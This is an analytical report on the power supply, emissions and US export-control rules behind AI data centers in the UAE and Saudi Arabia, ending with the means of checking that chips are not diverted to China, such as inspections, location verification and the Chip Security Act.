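Saudi Arabia can absorb its plans more easily because its grid is much larger. MEES reports that peak demand reached a record 77.08 gigawatts in 2025 and that electricity sales grew 8 percent to 349 terawatt-hours. The increase of about 26 terawatt-hours is as much as Humain's data centers would use in a year if the company met its 2030 target.

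### Who pays for cheap power

Cheap electricity saves a cluster's owner less than Gulf officials' emphasis on energy suggests. A discount of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour saves a site drawing 1 gigawatt $88 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networks for a gigawatt cost $26 billion, or $5.2 billion a year if the owner replaces them after five years. The discount equals less than 2 percent of that annual cost.

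The same discount on 5 gigawatts would cost the seller $438 million a year. The campus's tariff does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether it includes a discount. If it does, the loss falls on the government's budget, on other customers through higher bills, or on the state oil company if it supplies the fuel below its value. Either G42 or OpenAI would benefit, depending on whether the rent for the chips includes power.

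There is a reasonable case for charging data centers a low price for electricity in winter, but not in August. Abu Dhabi's 25 gigawatts of capacity could generate 219 terawatt-hours if it ran all year, more than twice its actual output, and much of the idle capacity is there to meet summer demand. In winter a data center uses plants that would otherwise sit idle, and its payments help cover their fixed costs, but in August it requires new plants. A fair tariff would therefore charge much more for demand on summer afternoons and evenings, which would also give the operator a reason to schedule training at other times.

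Subsidizing gas for power stations also costs the UAE money because it could sell that gas abroad. Supplying 5 gigawatts from combined-cycle plants would take about 275 billion cubic feet a year. According to EIA figures, that equals the capacity of the country's existing export terminal on Das Island, or 60 percent of the capacity of the terminal under construction at Ruwais, due in 2028. The UAE also consumed more gas than it produced in 2024, so extra generation would reduce exports or increase imports. For each $1 per million Btu that the export price exceeds the price power stations pay, the full campus would cost the UAE another $285 million a year. The gap widens when a crisis raises gas prices abroad. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* describes price spikes in 2026 that drove several Asian and European countries back to coal.

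Powering data centers in Saudi Arabia may reduce the country's oil exports. *A Commentary on the 2025 IEA Future of Electricity* (2025), from the Saudi energy research center KAPSARC, reports that the kingdom burned 1.167 million barrels a day in July 2025, the lowest for that month since 2019. Crude burning alone had fallen by 161,000 barrels a day in a year. If old oil-fired plants supplied 3 gigawatts of data centers, they would burn about 120,000 barrels a day and offset three-quarters of that drop.

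### Emissions per kilowatt-hour

A modern combined-cycle gas plant emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and a simple gas turbine without the steam stage emits about 0.55. If the UAE's gas plants average 0.4 to 0.5, the country's 2024 electricity mix averages 0.28 to 0.36 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the full campus would account for 12 to 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

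That average understates the emissions from a new load. The reactors already run as much as they can, so gas plants would supply most of the extra power until the UAE builds more clean capacity than it otherwise would have. On that basis, the campus would add 18 to 22 million tonnes.

Saudi power is dirtier, with renewables supplying just over 5 percent of generation in 2025 and fossil fuels almost all the rest, according to MEES. Emissions therefore lie between about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, if all the fossil generation used gas, and 0.7, if it all used oil.

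Masdar claims that its solar project will avoid 5.7 million tonnes of emissions a year. A constant gigawatt supplies 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, so this would mean avoiding 0.65 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, more than even a simple gas turbine emits. The company may be counting surplus daytime output or assuming that the project replaces very old plants. If it replaced a modern gas plant, the project would avoid about 3.5 million tonnes a year.

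Official plans would lower these figures. EWEC forecasts that emissions from power and water will fall by 45 percent while electricity demand rises by 70 percent, which implies a cut of about two-thirds per kilowatt-hour by 2033. *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (Rahman, 2025) reports the minister's target for the whole country. Both depend on new solar farms opening on time, and the campus will need power even if they are late.

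### Paying for speed in Texas

Texas also has hot summers. Hourly demand on its main grid, run by ERCOT, reached a record 91.1 gigawatts on July 22, 2026, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). Electricity prices did not spike that summer. An analyst told S&P Global that new supply had outpaced demand, and solar output reached nearly 29 gigawatts during the peak hour of one hot week, about three times its level at the 2023 peak. The grid's batteries were still charging at that hour, which left them full for the evening.

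Power is available, but a developer may have to wait to connect to the grid. EIA reports that ERCOT is auditing data centers' proposals to connect. Rystad Energy finds that developers are turning to gas turbines and fuel cells on their own sites. The Abilene campus, for example, has about 360 megawatts of gas turbines beside its buildings.

If small turbines burn 3,000 Btu more per kilowatt-hour than a large combined-cycle plant, a 1-gigawatt site spends about $90 million more a year on fuel, with gas at $3.50 per million Btu. But servers worth $26 billion lose about $430 million in value each month they wait for power, so a developer with chips on order will pay for the inefficient turbines. Avoiding delay also makes the $6.1 billion solar project in Abu Dhabi easier to justify. If it opens in 2027, it will have taken about two years to build, less time than a new customer would now wait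 for gas turbines.

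## Getting permission to export the chips

A developer with land, water and power still needs US permission to import AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. As of early December 2026, an approved company in the UAE can buy any number of AI chips without a license, while a buyer in Saudi Arabia needs a license for all of them.

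### The checks, in order

The exporter, usually a chip company or server maker, starts by classifying the item. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a chip falls under code 3A090.a if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The density threshold stops designers from avoiding the control by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Servers that contain 3A090.a chips fall under 4A090.a. The codes 3A090.b and 4A090.b cover weaker chips and their servers, and codes with a ".z" cover other equipment that contains controlled chips.

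TPP comes from a chip's specification sheet:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

TPP is calculated at the bit length that gives the highest result. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 60,000, more than 12 times the 4,800 threshold. The classification of chips for a frontier data center is therefore seldom in doubt.

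Next the exporter looks up the destination's Country Group. A country can belong to several.

| Group | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Close partners, eligible for the broadest exceptions | Japan, Germany, the UAE since July 2026 |
| D:1 | National security concern | China, Russia |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia |

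The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license for advanced computing items going to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, a smaller group of friendly countries. The UAE has its own rule.

The exporter then identifies every end user and the ultimate consignee, which is the party abroad that receives the chips. It also has to find out where each of them and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai counts as Chinese, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a presumption that the agency will deny it a license. The same rule relaxed the policy for some exports to China itself. BIS now reviews applications to sell the H200, an older chip with the same TPP as the H100, case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. A Chinese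 company may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Dubai.

Finally, the exporter determines what authorizes the shipment. A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, usually with conditions. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations for anyone who meets its terms. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the UAE's approved entities can receive advanced computing items without either.

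Part 744 of the EAR applies regardless of these answers. It restricts exports based on who will use an item and for what. An exporter who knows that chips will be put to a prohibited use needs a license even if the buyer is on an approved list. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking.

### How the rules reached the Gulf

The controls began with an October 7, 2022 rule aimed at China. A year later, BIS extended them to much of the Middle East because Chinese buyers had been using third countries to get restricted items (BIS, 2023). K&L Gates' *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls on Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) lists the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman among the countries added. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule,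 which would have required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against Biden's controls, arguing that they would push American allies toward Chinese suppliers, The National (2026) reported. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration had dropped the replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

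In the meantime, Gulf buyers depended on individual approvals. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, and BIS promised to monitor them continuously. G42's 35,000 chips would need about 80 megawatts, only two-fifths of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. Commerce did not explain how it would calculate the GB300 equivalent of other chips.

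### The UAE rule of July 10, 2026

BIS replaced that arrangement for the UAE with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a final rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rule moved the UAE out of groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concern) and D:4 and into A:5. For most countries, a move from D:4 to A:5 would have ended the license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name, for both the powerful ".a" items and the weaker ".b" items, but exempted exports if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on a specified list.

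| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | License Exception STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS promises favorable review | No | Not applicable |
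| Everyone else | No, but may ask to join the list | No | Not applicable |

License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization) covers sensitive goods such as military items and commercial satellites. BIS gave the American companies STA partly so they could equip their data centers with security gear such as thermal imaging cameras. G42 did not receive STA, so although it can import the chips without a license, it may need one for the cameras. Steptoe (2026) lists this among the rule's compliance pitfalls.

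The list's approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors, which make up a large part of the Emirati economy. G42's entry covers only its cloud company, while the American companies' entries cover all their subsidiaries. Khazna, the campus's builder, is not on the list. That shouldn't matter while Khazna is only the landlord, but shipping chips to it as their owner would require a license. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is not on the list either.

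The rule does not cap the number of chips for companies on the list, The Edge Singapore reported, and it attaches no security or reporting conditions like those Commerce placed on the 2025 approvals. Other companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review export licenses, has no stated role.

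#### The April 2027 deadline

G42's and Core42's approval expires 270 days after the rule took effect, but the rule's introduction and binding table describe the expiry slightly differently. Under the introduction, the two companies have until April 6, 2027 to "become U.S. companies" and must apply for renewed approval if they fail. Under the table, their approval ends on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 would need BIS to act even if it had met the condition. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as April 10, but the rule's text has April 6 in both places.

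Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define "U.S. companies". If incorporation in an American state were enough, G42 could comply within days. If BIS instead looked at where the headquarters and ultimate parent are located, as it does for Chinese companies, G42's Emirati owners would have to restructure the group or give up control. A lender or customer should ask G42 which definition it is trying to meet.

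The expiry affects most of Stargate UAE. The first 200 megawatts could receive all their chips before April, but the other 800 probably won't be ready for chips until 2028. If the approval lapses, chips already in the UAE can stay. New shipments to G42 would need a license, as would transferring installed chips to G42 from another company in the country. The American companies' approvals have no end date, so OpenAI or Oracle could avoid the problem by owning the chips. That would change the financing, because G42 is probably the current owner.

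#### MGX

BIS's promise to MGX is weaker than a listing. BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. The regulation itself doesn't mention the company. MGX still has to apply for each license, BIS can still attach conditions, and a later administration could drop the policy without amending a rule.

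### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

No other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman remain in group D:4, so sending an AI chip to any of them requires a license. Humain's approval for 35,000 GB300-equivalents is one such license, and its security and reporting conditions still apply.

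Chip exports to Saudi Arabia need a license even when the customer is American. Amazon and xAI can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without one, but their listings cover only the UAE, so both need a license for their projects with Humain in Saudi Arabia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the remote-access rule BIS issued in November 2026 adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. In those countries, BIS exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter files reports. It announced no such exemption for Saudi Arabia, so an American cloud company may now find it easier to equip its own data center in Malaysia than in Riyadh.

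Saudi Arabia could still get the same export terms as the UAE. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template if Washington extends similar terms to other Gulf partners. Until BIS publishes such a rule, anyone financing a Saudi or Qatari site should not count on license-free access and should allow time in the schedule for licensing.

### Renting computing to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed this position in 2014. The chips stayed in a permitted country, so nothing was exported to the customer.

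BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap on November 19. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while BIS collects comments, here until January 19, 2027. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that gives "significant" computing power to companies from group D:5 or Macau. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The rule applies wherever the data center is, and it covers indirect access, such as a Chinese company renting through a reseller in another country. Besides China and Russia, D:5 includes Iraq and Lebanon, which matters to a Gulf cloud company looking for regional customers.

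#### How much computing is "significant"

The limit is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. Dividing it by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips that reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | About 575 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | About 200 |

Two hundred GB300s fill fewer than three racks and draw less than half a megawatt, about 0.25% of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. Even Humain's 1.1-megawatt cloud would exceed the limit if it rented a little under half its capacity to Chinese companies, assuming it uses chips of the same generation.

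The limit prevents a customer from training a frontier model at any one provider. With 759 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, a customer would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training runs have already exceeded that number. The limit still allows ordinary commercial use. A Chinese company could run two copies of a large model, each on its own rack of GB300s, without exceeding it. The company could also rent from several unrelated providers, since BIS adds up computing only within one data center or a linked group of them.

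Data centers count as linked if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus would probably count together, and a cloud company with connected sites in several countries could have to add up all of those sites. The firm suggests operators consider separating the computers that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all such customers combined. Wiley's alert describes access given to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of companies in the plural. A cautious operator would count all such customers together until BIS clarifies the point.

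#### What operators have to do

The license requirement can still apply after the chips arrive. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the limit, whoever makes the change needs a license, even if it had no part in the original purchase. An operator also can't rely on the EAR's usual *de minimis* allowance, which exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American content.

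Data centers that were already serving D:5 or Macau companies above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides these applications case by case, so an operator who applies in February will probably be too late. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access services. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions should get legal advice about its past contracts as well as its current ones.

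BIS made one large exemption, for commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social media app shows each user. A Chinese social media company can therefore still run its recommendations on chips in the Gulf. The exemption will be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model, and the operator would have to know what its customer was running.

The rule also applies to approved entities in the UAE, because BIS put the control in part 744 and, under the July rule, approval does not override that part. G42 can buy a million chips without a license, but it needs one to rent more than about 200 GB300s to a Chinese company.

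### Model weights no longer need a license

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on model weights that BIS had never enforced. That control, code 4E091, would have required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights secret) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the code along with several license exceptions from the same rule.

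OpenAI therefore does not need a model-weights license to copy its latest model onto servers in Abu Dhabi. The general rules on prohibited users and uses still apply, but BIS would not normally review the transfer beforehand. Chip licenses can partly make up for this, because BIS can require a licensed buyer to protect everything on the machines, including the weights. BIS can do this in Saudi Arabia, but in the UAE, where approved entities need no license, it would have to rely on the older approvals or on agreements outside the regulation.

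The case for dropping the control is that developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, and that requiring a license for each transfer would slow every foreign deployment. But those commercial reasons may not be enough, because the theft of a frontier model would harm many people besides its developer.

### A shipment to Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American server maker ships 10,000 GB300s to the Abu Dhabi campus in January 2027. G42 will own them and OpenAI will use them.

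1. Each chip has a TPP of about 60,000, so the chips fall under 3A090.a and the servers under 4A090.a.
2. The UAE is in group A:5, but the license requirement for these codes still applies there.
3. G42 is the ultimate consignee and OpenAI is the end user. Both are on the approved list, and neither has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
4. The server maker needs no license, and no limit applies to the 10,000.
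5. It still has to check part 744, including whether either company plans to rent computing to D:5 customers.

People who use ChatGPT on these machines don't need to be on the list, because the EAR defines an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and they receive no chips. A company that rents the chips over a network probably isn't an end user either, which is why BIS needed a separate remote-access rule.

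Small changes to the facts change the answer:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The chips arrive in May 2027 and BIS has not renewed G42's approval | License needed |
| OpenAI owns the chips as well as using them | No license, and no expiry date |
| MGX owns the chips | License needed, with favorable review |
| Microsoft receives the chips at Khazna's building in Ajman | No license |
| G42 rents 250 of the chips to a Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary | License needed for the rental, decided case by case |

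### A shipment to Saudi Arabia

Take Humain's planned expansion with Nvidia: about 6,000 B300s, then about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, mostly for an unnamed American customer.

1. Both chips are far above the 3A090.a threshold.
2. Saudi Arabia is in group D:4, so the shipment needs a license.
3. Humain is the ultimate consignee. Its owners are Saudi, so no Chinese headquarters complicates the review. The American customer's nationality may help an application but doesn't replace one.
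4. Saudi Arabia has no approved list, so the exporter has to rely on the November 2025 approval or get a new license.

The 2025 approval probably isn't large enough. If the 18,000 GB300s planned for xAI count against Humain's allowance of 35,000, they and the 6,000 B300s would leave room for about 11,000 more. Nvidia's specifications make a Vera Rubin chip more than twice as fast as a GB300, so 21,000 of them would count as at least 42,000 GB300s, leaving Humain short by 31,000 or more. Even if xAI's chips had a separate license, the Vera Rubin order alone would exceed the allowance. BIS doesn't normally publish individual licenses, so Humain may already have permission for more. A lender should ask to see the license, check how it converts newer chips into GB300s, and read its conditions on who may use them.

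Amazon's plan for up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh would need export approval for more than four times the quantity that Commerce approved for Humain, even if none of the chips were faster than a GB300.

### The dispute over the rules

The administration defends the UAE rule mainly on grounds of alliance and trade. BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the change creates revenue for American technology companies. These are reasons to reward the UAE, but they have little bearing on whether chips will leak from it. More relevantly, BIS argued that the UAE now has an effective system for controlling sensitive trade and works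 closely with an American export control officer stationed there.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, attacked the rule the day BIS released it. In the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she objected to G42's license-free access and alleged a conflict of interest involving the Trump family's crypto company. The committee also published an August letter that asked the Commerce Secretary for the department's reasoning and cited a Politico report that staff had warned of major security risks. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) cited allegations that G42 had transferred technology to China.

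The industry's argument that strict controls drive allies to Chinese suppliers is a good reason to sell chips to the UAE, but a weaker reason to drop licensing. G42 already had a license for 35,000 chips, and BIS could have granted larger ones. License-free access saves the buyer time and lets it plan a campus that may need two million chips without fearing a refusal halfway through. But BIS can no longer examine each order and set conditions before the chips leave. The paperwork was a small burden. BIS estimated that the UAE rule would eliminate about 50 license applications a year and save $950.

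The November rule has drawn support from China hawks. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS (2026) justified the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, and disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. In principle, the two 2026 rules fit together reasonably well, since Washington lets trusted companies in the UAE buy freely but restricts whom they may serve. For these buyers, BIS must enforce its controls by finding out what happens inside a foreign data center over years of operation, rather than by refusing the export. According to The Capitol Forum,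 the head of BIS has called the agency's enforcement staff too small.

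## Checking that the export conditions are kept

The US government approved AI chip exports to the Gulf on the understanding that Chinese companies would neither receive the chips nor use them without permission. A buyer could break that understanding in three ways, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
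| Someone moves the chips on | Racks leave Abu Dhabi for a buyer in China | Missing serial numbers, a failed location check | Customer records |
| A barred customer uses the chips remotely | A Chinese company rents through a reseller | Ownership checks, payments, usage logs | Chip counts, location checks |
| Staff share know-how with a barred party | Engineers from the site advise a Chinese laboratory | Joint projects, investments, hiring, informants | Chip counts, location checks and most logs |

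Shared know-how is the hardest to detect. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, but much of what an engineer learns by running a large cluster is not controlled.

### The unpublished conditions

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain on the condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements, so the details may not have been settled at the time of approval. Commerce does not appear to have published them since. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether inspectors may enter without notice, whether the companies must report their customers' names, or what the penalty is for a breach.

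In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called for the conditions to be published, mainly because chipmakers and data center operators need to know the rules before they invest. It wanted common standards for site security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries. Publishing the conditions would also let a lender or a member of Congress judge whether they are strict. Commerce could reasonably keep the layout of a guarded building secret, but revealing how often an outside auditor visits would help a spy very little.

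BIS has published such conditions for China. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales there, in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a product at half the volume sold to customers in the United States, and requires the recipient to screen its customers and block unauthorized remote access. The public knows less about the terms on which Humain can buy American AI chips.

*Buying a brain*, an article in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, gives the fullest public account of the Saudi terms. The United States prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centers, and the talks covered how the chips would be stored, levels of access, the network they would join and American oversight of their operation. Saudi Arabia accepted safeguards but refused terms that would compromise its technological sovereignty. The article also describes American companies as managing the Gulf data centers, which is hard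 to reconcile with the fact that Humain itself sells cloud services to Saudi ministries.

The July 2026 rule made the 2025 conditions less important for the UAE. G42 should still have to honor them for chips it bought under the 2025 approval, but it is unclear whether they cover chips it now buys without a license.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its American chips under a set of security controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). G42 lists limits on physical and network access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and separation of the regulated machines from others. It says the controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls for federal computer systems, which is a weaker claim than having passed an assessment. The catalog has low, moderate and high baselines, and G42 does not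 specify which one it meets.

The approval is just as vague. G42's November 2025 press release called the RTE "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines, without naming an official or agency that approved it. G42 has said elsewhere that it developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and UAE governments, so American officials were probably closely involved. G42 names no outside auditor. BIS promised to monitor the 2025 approvals, but it would need logs that come from the company it is monitoring.

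G42 has also announced plans to add an "assurance framework" that would verify the chips' location and cryptographically track their use down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. But the framework was only a plan, and G42 gave no date for it. Token counts would measure how much work the chips did but not who ordered it, and they may not capture training at all. G42 would have to link each count to a customer whose identity someone else had checked.

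### Chinese equipment and Chinese ties

G42 used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies before its American deals. It promised to divest from Huawei, as Times of AI notes. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and two months later that it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 under an unpublished assurance agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments.

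The equipment promise is probably the better kept of the two. Microsoft and American officials had reasons to check it, and G42 could lose its chip supply over a single Huawei switch in the wrong room. Commerce's two later decisions in G42's favor are also some evidence, since the department can see intelligence that the public can't. But it also had diplomatic and commercial reasons to approve. Nobody has published an inventory or an inspection report.

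The evidence on G42's wider ties to China is weaker. Press reports in 2024 said that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company, took over management of the G42 technology fund that had held stakes in Chinese companies. If so, G42 cut its tie to those companies, but the emirate may still have one. The Capitol Forum also cited allegations that G42 transferred technology to China. These concern know-how as well as equipment, so a clean equipment inventory would not disprove them.

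Humain has a similar problem through its owners. A fund belonging to Aramco, which now holds 49 percent of Humain, joined a 2024 investment round in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu to its Entity List, which names organizations that face special export restrictions. The investment does not show that Humain has shared anything with Zhipu, but it means that a ban on Chinese equipment covers only part of what Washington worries about.

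### Known diversion cases

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorized countries, including China, but finds that nobody knows how many. American prosecutions give a lower bound:

- In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over a scheme that it said had sent about 400 Nvidia A100s to China, with Malaysia and Thailand as transit countries.
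- In December 2025 it announced a case in Texas involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.
- In March 2026 it accused three people of a conspiracy to send China AI chips worth $2.5 billion, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One was a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, as Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

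Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so $2.5 billion would equip about 96 megawatts, nearly half of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. Prosecutors allege that the servers went through a company in Southeast Asia and that the group set out dummy servers to satisfy inspectors.

Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Justice and Commerce departments are still examining whether buyers of Nvidia chips sent them on to China, and that Commerce has restricted seven Asian companies. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

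None of the smuggling in the three prosecutions is known to have gone through the Gulf, and none of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November is in the region. But the region came under the controls in 2023 because of worries about resale to China, and Reuters reported in January 2025, from a single unnamed source, that organized smuggling to China had been traced to the UAE as well as to Malaysia and Singapore. The lack of a prosecution is weak evidence about the new sites, because so few of their chips have arrived.

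### Inspectors and chip counts

BIS checks buyers abroad through end-use visits. An officer can visit before the agency decides on a license application, to see whether the buyer is real, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. Under the UAE rule, approved companies no longer apply for licenses, which removes the usual reason for the earlier visit. BIS may not have a full count of what these companies receive, because servers built in Taiwan can go straight to the Gulf without a US customs filing.

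BIS had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad to do this work in 2024. One is stationed in the UAE and also covers other countries. Officers need the host government's cooperation to carry out checks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains that BIS can tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent end-use checks. The UAE wants millions of chips, so it has good reason to let the officers in.

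One officer could still check a big site for missing hardware by sampling it. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 64,000 chips in about 890 racks. If the operator had sold nine of those racks, or about 1 percent, an officer who checked 250 racks chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. On the full 5-gigawatt campus, with about 22,000 racks, finding a 1 percent loss with the same confidence would take only about 300 checks, but that loss would be 16,000 chips. Catching a loss of nine racks there would mean checking more than 6,000.

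The inspector has to choose a random sample on the day of the inspection. Reading a chip's label is not enough, as the alleged dummy servers show, so each chip should identify itself with a cryptographic key while it is running.

### Location verification

Ping-based verification can also help to prove where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. A signal travels through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. An operator can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A server in Abu Dhabi would wait at least 60 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometers away. If a reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers.

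Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. That is enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from China, but not one building on the campus from the next. Well-resourced adversaries could also fake a location, for example by extracting a chip's key so that a machine in Abu Dhabi could respond in place of a chip in China. CSET therefore recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. It concludes that this would help enforcement at a feasible cost, but that the debate has given too little attention to the shortcomings.

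On November 30, 2026, before the law required it to, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips ("neoclouds") must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates the chips' locations from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It already monitors more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

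Core42 and Humain both seem to fit Nvidia's description, but Nvidia has not published a start date or a list of covered chips. Its signed reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which the Gulf is buying, so they would not cover Humain's AMD chips. CSET would prefer that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid a conflict of interest, but Nvidia is supplying the tool that checks its own customers.

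#### The Chip Security Act

As of early December 2026, no US law requires location verification, but one is close. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require some "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved a version in March. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on December 3 to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

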